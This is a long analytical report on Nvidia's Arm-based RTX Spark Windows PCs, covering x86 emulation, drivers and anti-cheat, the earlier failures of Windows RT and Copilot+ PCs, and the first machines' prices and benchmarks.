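Walker, writing for Nvidia, reports that the native version of Adobe Illustrator runs up to 30% faster on RTX Spark than the emulated one. The emulated version is therefore up to 23% slower than the native one (1 ÷ 1.3 is 0.77). Emulation may account for only part of that gap, because Adobe also optimised the native version for RTX Spark. Nvidia chose the example, and other programs could lose more or less speed.

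A fast enough processor can make up for a loss of that size, but RTX Spark has little speed to spare. According to AI Nexus Daily's *Nvidia’s AI Hardware Comes to Windows in RTX Spark PCs* (2026), the CPU cores in the DGX Spark's GB10, a closely related chip, are slower than those of the leading competitors. Nvidia's advantage is in programs that run mostly on the GPU. A GPU has its own instruction set, neither x86 nor Arm, and Nvidia's driver prepares the work for it. A game limited by the GPU therefore loses less to emulation than one limited by the CPU.

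### Drivers and anti-cheat software

Prism can translate only ordinary programs, which Windows keeps apart from one another and from the kernel, the core of the system. Many drivers, the software that lets Windows use particular devices, run inside the kernel, where they share its memory, call its internal functions and must respond to hardware signals within a tiny fraction of a second. On an Arm PC the kernel is Arm code, and Windows cannot load an x86 driver into it. Microsoft could in theory put an emulator in the kernel, but any mistake there could crash the whole machine or open it to attackers. Device makers therefore have to supply Arm versions of these drivers.

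This rarely matters for a keyboard, a memory stick or a recent printer, because Windows includes general-purpose drivers that work with most models. It is a problem for equipment such as laboratory instruments, older scanners and some audio interfaces. The manufacturer may have gone out of business, or may see no profit in writing a new driver for a product it stopped selling years ago. Some software also needs a kernel driver, including many antivirus products and programs that connect staff to a company network.

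Anti-cheat software is the best-known case among game players. Cheating programs alter a game's memory, for example to make opponents visible through walls, and the more advanced ones hide in the kernel. Many online games therefore install a kernel driver to detect cheats and won't run without it. An x86 version of that driver won't load on an Arm PC. The anti-cheat developer also has to allow for Prism, which resembles a cheat because it creates new code while the game runs.

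This has begun to change. Epic Games produced an Arm version of Easy Anti-Cheat, which many studios use, and brought its own game Fortnite to Arm-based Windows PCs in 2025. Nvidia's list of supporters in June 2026 included Riot Games and KRAFTON, whose biggest online games rely on anti-cheat drivers. Nvidia said they were "embracing" RTX Spark, which is not a promise that every game would work at launch.

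Microsoft can improve emulation for every program at once by updating Prism, but it depends on thousands of other companies to supply drivers one by one. Nvidia can at least supply the graphics driver, which matters most to its own customers. AI Nexus Daily quotes the analyst Anshel Sag on Nvidia's "extremely mature drivers", though most of Nvidia's experience with Windows drivers comes from x86 machines.

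### Native programs in late 2026

Common office software is no longer much of an obstacle to using Arm PCs. Microsoft's Office and Teams, Google's Chrome and the video-calling program Zoom all have native Arm versions. Microsoft estimated in 2024 that people spent nearly 90% of their computing time in programs with native Arm versions. That figure can understate the remaining obstacle, because someone may have bought their computer for a program they use only 10% of the time.

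Adobe's programs used to be a weak point and are now Nvidia's best example. Walker's account from November lists native versions of Illustrator and InDesign. Adobe is also publicly testing the first native version of Substance 3D Painter, which artists use to colour 3D models. Photoshop had been native for years, but photographers needed emulation for Camera Raw, the part that opens unprocessed photographs, which Adobe has now made native. Nvidia announced in June that Adobe was rebuilding Photoshop from the ground up, but by November Adobe had shown only a preview of the new image-processing engine.

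Camera Raw illustrates a wider problem with plug-ins, the add-ons that extend a larger program. An ordinary native Arm program can't load an x86 plug-in, so a musician with 50 plug-ins may have to run the x86 version of the main program even when a native one exists. Microsoft's partial remedy, Arm64EC, is a way to compile a program so that native code and emulated 64-bit code can work together. Office uses it, which lets companies keep many of their old Excel add-ins, but each developer must choose to adopt it.

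Most Windows games are still x86 programs, and players on Arm PCs depend on Prism to run them. Nvidia advertises more than 1,000 games and applications with its RTX features, but that figure covers all PCs, and most of the software is not native to Arm. More than 100 software companies have promised to support RTX Spark in some way.

For many developers, recompiling a program for Arm takes little time. Testing a second version, replacing any component that exists only for x86, and answering customers' questions for years take more work. Arm has perhaps 3–6% of new Windows PCs and a smaller share of those already in use, so a small company can reasonably decide not to make an Arm version. Nvidia can make one more worthwhile by lending engineers or paying for the work. The Miami Herald reported that Nvidia could devote more resources to this effort than any incumbent or would-be rival.

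Better software may not be enough. TrendForce's *As COMPUTEX Nears, Has x86 Already Won the PC Battle Against Arm?* (2026) cites a Taiwanese columnist who found that Windows on Arm had not kept gaining market share, even though its software support had been reasonable over the previous two years.

### Company buyers and a chip at every price

An IT department that manages 10,000 laptops wants them to be as alike as possible. It has to test each program, driver and security product before it gives staff a new kind of machine, and it would have to repeat much of that testing for a second instruction set. One accounting program that fails on Arm can rule out the purchase, even if everything else runs faster. Managers also get little credit if the change goes well.

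Companies do sometimes accept the trouble of leaving x86. Macs made up 11% of PCs sold to US businesses in 2025, up 2.4 percentage points in a year, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in longform.social (2026). All new Macs have Arm processors, so the instruction set by itself does not put companies off. But a company that buys Windows laptops expects its old Windows programs to work, whereas it knows that Macs need Mac software.

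Microsoft's main offer to these buyers is control over AI agents. An agent that can open files and send messages is a security risk on a work computer, since a mistake or a malicious web page could lead it to leak private data. Microsoft is adding functions to Windows that give an agent its own identity, confine it to certain parts of the machine and apply rules that the buyer sets. Nvidia's OpenShell software adds more rules. It can keep sensitive requests on the PC and disguise personal details in requests sent to a cloud model.

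Price is a more basic obstacle. In 2025, Heise reported signs that many companies were buying the cheapest notebooks available for the move to Windows 11. AMD keeps older processors on sale for such machines, some under several successive names. A PC maker can use x86 in everything from a $300 student laptop to a $5,000 workstation, with the same software and largely the same support staff. RTX Spark covers only the upper part of that range.

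Persuading PC makers to offer an Arm model is easier. By IDC's count, Lenovo, HP, Dell and ASUS shipped two-thirds of all PCs in the first quarter of 2026, and all four have signed up for RTX Spark. They have good reason to want another supplier, because Intel ran short of chips and a third strong bidder helps them negotiate. But signing up doesn't commit them to selling many Arm PCs. Dell, for example, can put Nvidia's chip in one expensive laptop and keep x86 in the rest.

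### What each ally gains

| Company | Main contribution | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPU, CUDA software, money and engineers | Payment for the main processor as well as the graphics, and more developers who use its software |
| Microsoft | Windows for Arm, Prism, controls for agents | A Windows answer to Apple's laptops, and less dependence on Intel and AMD |
| Arm | Instruction set and core designs | A royalty on every chip |
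| MediaTek | CPU design work, memory controller, wireless | A share of the market for expensive PCs, where it had little presence |

CUDA may matter more to Nvidia than laptop sales. A developer who writes an AI program with CUDA on an RTX Spark laptop can later run it with few changes on Nvidia's data-centre chips, which earn the company much more than laptops do. Nvidia therefore has a reason to keep making PC chips even if they bring in little profit for several years.

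Arm takes the least risk because it collects royalties from Nvidia, Qualcomm and Apple, so it gains whichever of them wins. MediaTek's shares rose more than 5% in Taipei on the day of the announcement, but MediaTek could lose its role in the project if Nvidia later designs the CPU on its own.

Microsoft is the Nvidia ally whose commitment is hardest to judge. It also sells Windows for x86 PCs, and would be foolish to neglect the processors in more than 90% of its customers' machines. Stratechery argues that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has no particular loyalty to Windows. At the conference where Nadella promoted RTX Spark, Microsoft also showed Project Solara, a plan for small devices that run agents mostly in the cloud. Solara uses Android, and its chip partners are Qualcomm and MediaTek. Stratechery found it much more interesting than Nvidia's PC, but called it "vaporware"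 for now.

### How Apple left Intel

Apple has already moved its whole Mac line from x86 to Arm. It announced the plan in June 2020, sold the first Macs with its own M1 processor that November and replaced the last Intel model in June 2023. Most Mac users had little trouble with the change.

Apple prepared by removing support for 32-bit programs in 2019, which left its translator, Rosetta 2, with less to handle. Rosetta translates most of a program before its first run, while Prism translates mainly while the program runs. Apple also gave the M1 a mode that follows the x86 order of memory operations, which avoids much of the slowdown that emulation otherwise causes. The M1 was so much faster than the Intel chips it replaced in ordinary laptops that many translated programs ran about as well as before.

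Apple's control over both the hardware and the operating system mattered at least as much as the engineering. Once Apple stopped selling Intel Macs, every new Mac customer had an Arm machine, so a developer who ignored Arm would eventually lose all its Mac customers. In 2025 Apple said it would soon stop releasing new versions of macOS for Intel Macs, and it set a date for withdrawing most of Rosetta. Its developers knew what to expect because Apple had already changed instruction sets twice, in the 1990s and the 2000s.

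Microsoft can't give Windows developers a deadline like that. Lenovo, HP and Dell decide which processors to buy, and their customers can always choose x86. If Microsoft stopped supporting x86 programs, it would remove the main reason many companies use Windows. Microsoft also doesn't design the chip, so it has to persuade Nvidia, Qualcomm and Arm to improve emulation in hardware.

Intel lost Apple as a processor customer, but it did not lose the Windows market. Windows Central's *ARM CPUs predicted to hit 30% PC market share by 2026* cites a 13.5% share for Macs in the third quarter of 2022, an unusually strong quarter for Apple. Four years later, the figure was 9.8%. Most Windows buyers stayed with Windows throughout that period, even though faster and more efficient Arm laptops were on sale.

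### Whether the alliance can break the hold

The optimistic case for Arm assumes that x86 programs now run well enough on it for buyers to ignore the instruction set. This is probably true for someone who writes documents, browses the web and edits photographs. Intel and AMD can reply that their machines run all of those programs without translation, and also support old scanners and online games that may not work on Arm. They don't need to prove that emulation is bad, because a buyer who is unsure whether one important program will work on Arm can choose an x86 PC.

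Nvidia's influence over developers should reduce that doubt, and Adobe's progress suggests that it already has. But Adobe still makes x86 versions, so its new native Arm programs remove a reason to avoid Arm without giving anyone a reason to leave x86. New native programs may also help Qualcomm, whose laptops can run most of them, except for the parts that depend on Nvidia's GPU.

Nvidia's advantages over Qualcomm are its graphics and CUDA. AI Nexus Daily cites estimates that put Nvidia's share of the GPU market above 90%, and most software that benefits from a GPU works best on Nvidia's. According to the research firm Counterpoint, cited by Benzinga, games, 3D graphics, AI development and workstations had remained mostly on x86 even after Apple and Qualcomm made Arm a credible choice for laptops. Nvidia is strongest in those fields, so it has a better chance of moving them to Arm than any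 company before it.

Nvidia's software also runs on x86 PCs, which makes it less of a reason to switch to Nvidia's processors. A game player or a 3D artist can buy a laptop with an Intel or AMD processor and a separate Nvidia GPU, and get CUDA and DLSS while still running every old program. Nvidia has also agreed to supply graphics technology for Intel's own PC chips. Nvidia's chip lets its GPU use up to 128 GB of memory directly, which a laptop with a separate GPU can't offer, but AMD already sells x86 chips with large pools of unified memory. Nvidia's advantage is therefore narrower than its share of the GPU market suggests. It is the combination of CUDA and very large memory in a thin laptop, which so far matters mainly to AI developers and some artists.

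That group would grow if ordinary users came to want AI models on their own machines. IDC's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Are Betting the Future of the PC Is Agents* (2026) describes this as the central bet behind RTX Spark. It argues that models anyone can download make the bet plausible for the next year or two. In the longer term, the bet succeeds only if the companies with the best models change how they do business, presumably by letting customers run those models outside the companies' data centres. They have little incentive to do that while they charge for each use. A user who relies on cloud models needs no special processor, which suits Intel and AMD. The new controls for agents are also part of Windows, so there is no obvious technical reason for x86 PCs to lack them.

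Companies will be slower to switch. An article on longform.social uses a forecast by Futurum Research to suggest that RTX Spark may at first mostly affect premium and specialist machines. Futurum expects purchases of AI PCs to slow in 2026, because many companies have just replaced their computers to get off Windows 10, and expects another wave of upgrades around 2028. Nvidia plans to release its next PC chip that year, and could compete for those orders if the chip is cheap enough for an ordinary office laptop. Intel and AMD have until then to improve their own chips, and they can cut prices if they must.

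Forecasters still expect Arm to gain a lot. TrendForce (2026) predicts that 34.2% of notebooks will have Arm processors by 2029, and Counterpoint Research's *Dawn of the Local AI Inference Machine* (2026) predicts 33% of laptops by 2030. Both totals include Macs, and TrendForce's includes Chromebooks. If Macs keep about 12% of the laptop market and Arm-based Chromebooks have 5%, Windows on Arm would need about 17% to reach these totals, several times its current share. x86 would still be in about two-thirds of new laptops. In TrendForce's forecast, as reprinted by I-Connect007, x86 Windows machines with AI hardware make up half of the notebook market in 2029 by themselves.

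Such forecasts have been much too high before. Around the end of 2022, Windows Central reported that the research firm Canalys predicted Arm would have 30% of the PC market by 2026. Mercury estimated that Arm had less than half that share in the first quarter of 2026, most of it from Macs.

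## Why Microsoft's earlier AI PCs sold weakly

Microsoft made two big attempts to sell Arm-based Windows machines before RTX Spark. Windows RT, released in 2012, ran on Nvidia's processors and failed within a year. Copilot+ PCs, released in 2024, ran on Qualcomm's processors at first and were also Microsoft's first attempt to sell PCs by promoting their AI features. Most of the PC makers that now back Nvidia also backed Copilot+ PCs, but those machines sold weakly.

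### Windows RT and Nvidia's Tegra chip

Windows RT was a version of Windows 8 for Arm processors. Microsoft's first tablet, the Surface RT, ran it on Nvidia's Tegra 3. The tablet came with Office and the familiar Windows desktop, but *Windows RT and Surface RT* explains that owners could install only the new-style apps introduced with Windows 8, not their old Windows programs. XDA's *Surface RT good Windows RT bad* describes the app store as "barren".

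Price was not the main reason Microsoft's Surface RT sold weakly. Scientific American's *Microsoft attacks iPad to unload Surface RT inventory* gives an original price of $499, $100 less than an iPad with the same storage, and Microsoft later cut it to $349. Microsoft had made far more tablets than it could sell, and Dice's *Microsoft's Surface RT Doomed from Day One* (2013) reports a $900 million charge for the unsold stock in the quarter to June 2013.

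Nvidia lost money as well. According to TechYes' *Nvidia earnings hit by Windows RT failure*, Huang put the damage at up to $300 million and did not expect the business to return soon. Asus, now one of the first makers of RTX Spark PCs, wrote down the value of its Windows RT tablets. eWeek reported that Asus then went back to Intel's x86 chips because they could run older programs. Nvidia supplied a newer Tegra for one more Surface, but Microsoft never let Windows RT users upgrade to Windows 10.

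This failure was mostly due to a lack of compatible programs, a problem that emulation has since mostly solved. Asus's quick exit is still relevant because it shows that a PC maker can adopt a new processor and drop it after one bad season, since Intel and AMD always have a replacement ready.

### The Copilot+ PC programme

Microsoft's *Introducing the ultimate Copilot+ PCs* (2024) presented a new Surface Pro and Surface Laptop on 20 May 2024. Lenovo, Samsung, Dell, HP, Acer and Asus also announced Copilot+ PCs. A Copilot+ PC needed 16 GB of memory, 256 GB of storage and an NPU capable of at least 40 trillion operations a second.

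At first, only Qualcomm's Snapdragon X Elite and X Plus met the NPU requirement. According to Meyer's *Microsoft's Copilot+ push could be a pivotal moment* (2024), Qualcomm was also the only company allowed to supply Arm processors for Windows PCs until the end of 2024. Meyer expected Apple and Intel to be the big losers if Microsoft's plan worked. But Qualcomm's head start in AI hardware lasted only months, because AMD's Ryzen AI 300 and Intel's Core Ultra 200V both passed the 40-trillion mark that year. Those chips also ran x86 programs without translation.

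Microsoft promised features that no other PC could run. Cocreator made pictures from a rough sketch and a written description, and Auto Super Resolution sharpened the image in games. The main attraction was Recall, which took frequent screenshots and let the user search them in ordinary language. Someone could look for "the blue sofa I saw last week" without remembering which website it was on.

Security researchers soon found that early versions of Recall stored this record unencrypted, so anyone who got into the machine could read it. Microsoft postponed Recall in June 2024, days before the first Copilot+ PCs went on sale, and again at the end of October. It redesigned the feature so that users had to turn it on and prove their identity to open it. Microsoft released Recall to the public in April 2025, so Copilot+ PCs lacked the feature it had advertised most for their first ten months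 on sale.

### How many Copilot+ PCs were sold

Tom's Hardware's *Copilot PCs represent only a tiny fraction of laptop sales* reports the earliest estimate, in which Mercury Research put laptops with a fast enough NPU at less than 10% of shipments in the third quarter of 2024. Mercury's president, Dean McCarron, warned that the estimate was highly uncertain, so it is best read as an upper limit.

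A later IDC estimate was much smaller. It put Copilot+ PCs at 1.9% of all PCs and 2.3% of Windows PCs in the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose* (2025). IDC (2025) counted 63.2 million PCs in that quarter, so 1.9% was about 1.2 million machines. Apple shipped 5.5 million Macs in the same quarter.

Microsoft said Copilot+ PCs were 15% of premium PCs sold in the 2024 holiday season. This could be consistent with IDC's figure. If nearly all Copilot+ PCs were premium models, and premium models were about an eighth of the market, then 15% of premium sales would be about 1.9% of all sales. Microsoft had not published a newer sales figure when Engadget asked for one in late 2025.

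Snapdragon X must have had less of the PC market in early 2025 than the 1.9% held by Copilot+ PCs, because practically all Snapdragon X laptops were Copilot+ PCs and so were some Intel and AMD laptops. A year later, all Arm chips outside Macs, including those in Chromebooks, had about 5%. In 2024 Qualcomm and some laptop makers had predicted that Snapdragon X would take half of the Windows market within five years.

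### Why "AI PC" sales look strong

Other statistics from the same period seem to show much stronger sales, mostly because of a broader definition of AI PCs. The research firm Omdia estimated that AI PCs made up 42.5% of PC shipments in the third quarter of 2025, and forecast 55% for 2026 and 75% by 2029. Omdia's category includes Macs and PCs with NPUs too slow to meet Microsoft's requirement.

| Period | What was counted | Share | Share of what | Estimate by |
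|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | Laptops with an NPU fast enough for Copilot+ | Under 10% | Total shipments | Mercury |
| Holidays 2024 | Copilot+ PCs | 15% | Premium PCs | Microsoft |
| Q1 2025 | Copilot+ PCs | 1.9% | All PCs | IDC |
| Q3 2025 | AI PCs, broadly defined | 42.5% | All PCs | Omdia |
| October 2026 | Copilot+ PCs | Over 40% | Laptops being built for business | Microsoft |

By 2025 Intel, AMD and Apple were putting NPUs into most of their new laptop processors, so anyone who replaced an old laptop was likely to get one. Many people replaced theirs that year because Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 on 14 October. Omdia analyst Kieren Jessop told Engadget that a customer goes to buy a device and it "just so happens to have an NPU". IDC reached the same conclusion, according to Digital Trends' *Sorry, Microsoft — AI isn't the reason people are buying new laptops*.

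HP's results fit this explanation. In its last results before June 2026, HP reported strong demand for AI PCs, particularly from companies, but its total PC sales were shrinking. If AI were persuading customers to replace machines they would otherwise have kept, total sales would probably have held up better. HP's AI PCs seem mostly to have taken sales from its other PCs.

The last row of the table is the best evidence on Microsoft's side, because it suggests that the hardware did spread. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Touts 'Hybrid Intelligence,' Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*, reports a claim by Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, that over 40% of laptops being built for business are Copilot+ PCs, or tens of millions a year. Arm's share outside Macs was far too small to account for that, so most of those laptops must have Intel or AMD processors, even though the programme began as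 Qualcomm's chance to displace x86.

Davuluri also said that PCs run more than 2 trillion inferences a month locally, an inference being one run of an AI model. Spread over 50 million PCs, that is about 40,000 a month each, which could reflect only light use. If blurring the background in a video call takes one inference per frame, a 22-minute call at 30 frames a second would take about that many.

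### Testing the explanations

The simplest explanation for the weak sales is that the exclusive features had little value. Reviewers thought so from the start. Tom's Guide's *I interviewed Microsoft's Surface exec about Copilot+* (2024) found Recall neat but no reason to upgrade, and Engadget's reviewer did not find it very useful either after using the finished version for some time. No better feature came later, and Windows Central's *AI PCs in 2026* (2026) still describes Recall as one of the few AI features that use the NPU.

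In March and April 2025, the research firm Canalys surveyed companies that sell technology to businesses and got a similar answer. TechRadar's *AI PCs are here* reports that 73% knew about Copilot+ PCs, but only a third thought AI capabilities were important in purchasing decisions. A lack of awareness among sellers therefore doesn't explain the weak sales.

The features were thin largely because the AI services people wanted, such as ChatGPT, ran in data centres and worked equally well on a five-year-old laptop. Microsoft's own Copilot assistant did not use the NPU, despite sharing its name with the PCs. In October 2025, two days after Windows 10 support ended, Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025) announced voice commands and an assistant that can see the screen for all Windows 11 machines. Only one of the new features, a small one for sending Zoom invitations, needed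 an NPU. Windows Central's *Microsoft's first Windows 11 preview build of 2026* (2026) then reported that a formerly exclusive feature, which describes images aloud for blind users, was coming to every PC. By then, it was hard to identify what buyers would lose by choosing a PC without the label.

The effect of price is harder to separate from the other causes. Briefly's *Microsoft insists Copilot+ PCs are 'empowering the future'* repeats a figure that buyers paid 57% more on average, but some of the difference paid for more memory and newer processors. Microsoft's behaviour in 2026 is better evidence. When memory became expensive, it released versions of two smaller Surface models with 8 GB, half the Copilot+ minimum. Windows Central's *Microsoft accidentally made a better Surface by failing its own AI requirements* points out that these machines lose all the exclusive Copilot+ features.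 Microsoft evidently judged that buyers would rather have the lower price. Few people would pay extra for an NPU, though they accepted one when it came with an ordinary laptop.

Compatibility can't explain the weak sales of Copilot+ PCs as a group. By the first quarter of 2025, buyers could choose Intel and AMD models that ran all their old software, yet the category still had only 1.9% of the market. The comparison is imperfect because those models were new and expensive. But compatibility helps explain why Qualcomm did worse than its rivals once the hardware became common. The sellers in the Canalys survey listed interoperability among their concerns, and Snapdragon laptops had never been good for games.

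The evidence suggests that Recall, which many commentators blame for the weak sales, did more harm to the Copilot+ brand than to sales. Sales were weak both before and after its release, and from 2025 buyers who disliked the feature could leave it off. Windows Latest argues that people came to associate the Copilot+ label with software that would spy on them. This is plausible, and companies with confidential files on their laptops had good reason to worry. The effect on sales remains uncertain without a survey asking people why they did not buy a Copilot+ PC.

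The best counter-evidence is an IDC survey, presented in *Don't fall behind* (Mainelli, 2026), in which 75% of US organisations expected to have deployed their first Copilot+ PCs by the end of 2026. More than half expected such machines to make up at least half of their PCs by then. Qualcomm paid for the publication, and companies may have dropped plans they made before the worst of the memory shortage. Even if they kept to them, the survey shows that companies were buying the hardware, which so many new business laptops include, but not that they wanted the AI.

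### What the programme achieved

Copilot+ seems to have done more to improve Windows laptops than to sell AI. PC makers had long sold Windows machines with 8 GB of memory, which is tight for running a modern browser and a video call together. Microsoft's 16 GB minimum for Copilot+ PCs pushed them to offer more, and buyers benefited whether or not they used AI.

That improvement has proved fragile. Gizmodo's *Two Years After Copilot+, Nvidia Is Shoving AI Into PCs Again* (2026) argues that it backfired because PC makers had committed to more memory before AI data centres drove up the price. Microsoft itself then returned to 8 GB.

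Arm's gains have lasted. Microsoft had been selling Windows on Snapdragon chips for years before 2024, but *Hybrid AI Agents, Orchestration, and the Real Reason Microsoft is Fixing Windows* (2026) calls those PCs "lackluster" and says nobody was using them. The 2024 launch gave Microsoft a reason to replace its emulator and to persuade developers such as Adobe to support Arm. Engadget's reviewer came to love a Surface with a Snapdragon chip, which they had never expected to do.

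Nvidia now benefits from that work without having paid for most of it. Qualcomm's head of PC chips, Kedar Kondap, told reporters in June that RTX Spark was a good endorsement of the growing range of non-x86 software, and that Qualcomm had "led the way". He has a point, but Qualcomm has little market share.

### How Microsoft dropped the label

PC makers began backing away from AI branding before Microsoft did. Dell revived its XPS laptop name in January 2026, a year after dropping it, and admitted that AI by itself did not sell PCs. Windows users also complained that Microsoft had put Copilot buttons everywhere, even in the simple text editor Notepad. HotHardware's *Windows 11 Pulls Back Copilot Features As Microsoft Rethinks AI Strategy* reports that Microsoft shelved several planned additions.

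The change became obvious at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, which opened on 2 June 2026. *Build 2026* (Foley, 2026) describes the event as almost entirely about agents. According to PCMag's *At Build 2026, Microsoft Sent a Clear Message* (2026), Microsoft did not mention Copilot+ PCs, and the only person who raised their features with PCMag's reporter was a protester. Nadella told developers that their local AI programs could now use GPUs and run on "all of the install base". Under the old policy, a desktop PC with a powerful Nvidia graphics card could not run Recall because it had no NPU.

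Microsoft left out the Copilot+ label when it revealed the Surface Laptop Ultra, which uses RTX Spark. Yet Brett Ostrum, who runs the Surface business, told Gizmodo the same week that the laptop still carried the brand, and it has the required NPU. Windows Latest suspects that Nvidia didn't want its new chip associated with a damaged brand. Another possible reason for the omission is that much weaker laptops share the label, so it would undersell this one. RTX Spark's GPU should be roughly six times as fast as the Copilot+ minimum, by the measure that makers use for NPUs.

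Microsoft had only partly dropped the Copilot+ PC label by June 2026. Its *Computex 2026 empowering a billion users with Windows across the ecosystem* (2026), published on 10 June, still called Acer's new laptops Copilot+ PCs. Six days later, Microsoft's *Introducing the next Surface Pro and Surface Laptop* (2026) launched machines with Qualcomm's second-generation Snapdragon X2. No Surface released in 2026 has the label in its name, according to Windows Central, quoted in Slashdot's *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?* (2026).

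Ostrum confirmed the change in a September interview for *Microsoft backs away from Copilot PC branding as OEMs abandon the label* (Bowden, 2026), saying that new Surface PCs would support the same features but no longer be called Copilot+ PCs. Kondap said the same for Qualcomm, according to TechSpot's *Nobody wanted an "AI PC," so Microsoft stopped calling it that* (2026). The Copilot+ requirements still exist behind the scenes, which is why Davuluri could quote a Copilot+ figure two weeks later.

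Microsoft now uses the phrase "hybrid intelligence" for Windows running small tasks on the PC and sending difficult ones to the cloud. At an event on 7 October, Microsoft described a Copilot that could gather the files someone needs for a tax return from across their laptop without using the cloud (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*). Bowden (2026), in *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs*, describes the features as reviving the older machines after a period of stagnation.

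### Which causes of failure RTX Spark removes

RTX Spark gives people reasons other than AI to buy a PC. Ostrum told Gizmodo that the Copilot+ range most lacked a thin, light, powerful laptop with good battery life. Buyers who wanted power had to accept a gaming laptop whose battery ran down quickly. Snapdragon laptops could not fill that gap because their graphics were too weak, but RTX Spark might.

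RTX Spark machines also offer more substantial AI than earlier AI PCs did. In *Nvidia's AI PC push banks on unproven demand beyond niche users*, Soni and Rooprai describe the earlier features as modest, such as transcription and image editing. RTX Spark machines with enough memory can run models that write software, and Microsoft is shrinking its own coding model by about 80% to fit on them. Developers already have plenty of programs that use Nvidia's GPUs, whereas few ever wrote for NPUs.

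Nvidia can also count on some customers who wanted local AI before its chip existed. Gizmodo notes that a growing number of people buy Apple's small Mac mini desktops just to run OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Microsoft seems to want Apple's customers too. It offered up to $1,000 to anyone who traded in a MacBook Pro for a Surface Laptop Ultra before 23 November, and sales won that way take no business from Intel or AMD.

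Compatibility is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2024 and a far smaller one than in 2012. Driver trouble still affects players of some online games, who are among the people most likely to want Nvidia's graphics, though Microsoft now dismisses it as a problem for certain businesses with old printers.

Price is a bigger problem for the Surface Laptop Ultra, which starts at $2,599, than it was for the first Copilot+ PCs, which started at $999. Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research told Soni and Rooprai that most PCs sold over the next several years would still be traditional Windows machines with Intel, AMD or Qualcomm chips. A developer who spends hundreds of dollars a month on cloud models might recover the extra cost within a year, but an office worker who uses a free chatbot never would.

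RTX Spark PCs also still compete with cloud models. According to Millward, Microsoft itself describes the PCs as offering last year's frontier capabilities, or roughly what the best models could do a year ago. That may be enough for sorting files or fixing simple bugs, but for harder work many buyers will want this year's models, which they can use from any laptop. Kondap also said that many agents already ran well on Snapdragon machines.

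Trust could become a bigger problem with agents than it was with Recall, because agents can take actions, while Recall only recorded what users did. Execution Containers, the Windows feature for confining agents, became generally available only in October, so it is too early to know whether it will satisfy cautious IT departments.

Microsoft has also given up the exclusive Windows features that were supposed to sell Copilot+ PCs. This is probably the right decision for Microsoft, since the exclusivity annoyed people and sold few PCs. But it means most of the new Windows features will not give buyers a reason to choose Nvidia's chip over Intel's or AMD's.

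## How the first RTX Spark machines compare with Intel and AMD machines

RTX Spark laptops went on sale on 16 October 2026, a day after reviewers published their first tests, and compact desktops followed on 18 November. Reviewers liked the laptops' graphics and how fast they ran AI models, but several complained about the price. So far the new machines clearly beat Intel's and AMD's only at a few specialised jobs.

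### What the machines cost

Nvidia sells a full version of the chip with 20 CPU cores and a lesser version with 18. Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week* reports six PC makers at the launch, all targeting well-paid creative workers and developers.

The leaked Morgan Stanley price estimate in June was $1,799 to $2,899. *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks* (Chiappetta, 2026) gives a starting price of $2,599 for the platform, 44% above the bottom of that range. *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review* (Barr, 2026) lists a Surface Laptop Ultra with the lesser chip and 24 GB of memory at about that price. The version Barr tested, with the full chip and 128 GB, costs about $5,900, twice the top of the estimate.

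The other laptop prices below come from Killian's *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review* (2026) and Jon Peddie Research's *First look at the Asus ProArt P16 powered by Nvidia’s RTX Spark* (2026). Voltgrid News found the desktop prices on the makers' US stores on 28 November (*A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo*, 2026).

| RTX Spark machine | Type | Memory | US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Laptop Ultra, lesser chip | Laptop | 24 GB | about $2,600 |
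| HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | Laptop | 32 GB | $3,199 |
| Asus ProArt P16 | Laptop | 64 GB | $4,400 |
| Surface Laptop Ultra, full chip | Laptop | 128 GB | about $5,900 |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | Desktop | 128 GB | $6,000 |
| Dell Creator Edition Desktop | Desktop | 128 GB | $7,590 |

Memory is a large part of the cost. Jon Peddie Research says expensive memory has raised prices across the industry, so x86 machines with as much memory have become more expensive too. PC makers also price similar hardware very differently, with Dell charging $1,590 more than Microsoft for a desktop with the same amounts of memory and storage.

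Most of the test results below are for the full chip, because that is what Nvidia and Microsoft lent to reviewers. The cheapest Surface, at $2,600, has a sixth fewer graphics cores and less than a fifth of the memory, so its buyers will get a noticeably different computer from the ones reviewed.

### CPU speed

Reviewers largely agree that the CPU is strong in programs that use many cores and weak in those that use only one. Chiappetta found this, as did Hellard (2026) in *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra has all the on-device AI*. Single-core speed matters a lot in everyday use because much of the work of opening a web page or recalculating a spreadsheet happens in sequence. Killian found HP's laptop underwhelming in web and office programs, even in a $6,229 version.

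Scores that leaked before the launch fit these verdicts. TweakTown's *RTX Spark multi-core CPU benchmarks outperform AMD's 'Strix Halo'* reports Geekbench scores of 2,570 on one core and 23,126 on all 20. In Cinebench 2026, which renders a 3D picture, an early Surface Laptop Ultra scored 540 on one core and 5,771 on all cores, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Cinebench score spotted, matches the Apple M3 MAX*. Notebookcheck compared a leaked Cinebench score with those of other chips in its database. The table shows the rivals' scores.

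| | Geekbench, all cores | Cinebench 2026, all cores |
|---|---|---|
| RTX Spark, leaked score | 23,126 | 5,771 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | Slower | About level |
| Intel Core Ultra 9 275HX | Slower | – |
| Intel Core Ultra X9 388H | – | About level |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite | Faster | Faster |
| Apple M3 Max | – | About level |
| Apple M4 Pro | Faster | – |
| Apple M5 Max | – | Faster |

The two programs rank RTX Spark differently against AMD's chip, probably because they load a processor in different ways. Geekbench runs short tasks with pauses between them, so a chip can briefly draw extra power without overheating. Cinebench keeps every core busy for minutes, so its results depend more on cooling and the PC maker's power limit. Notebookcheck reports limits of 80 watts for long jobs and 95 watts for short ones. TweakTown reports that the leaked run drew only about 50 watts and used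 a hidden high-performance setting and unfinished drivers. A finished laptop could therefore score higher or lower.

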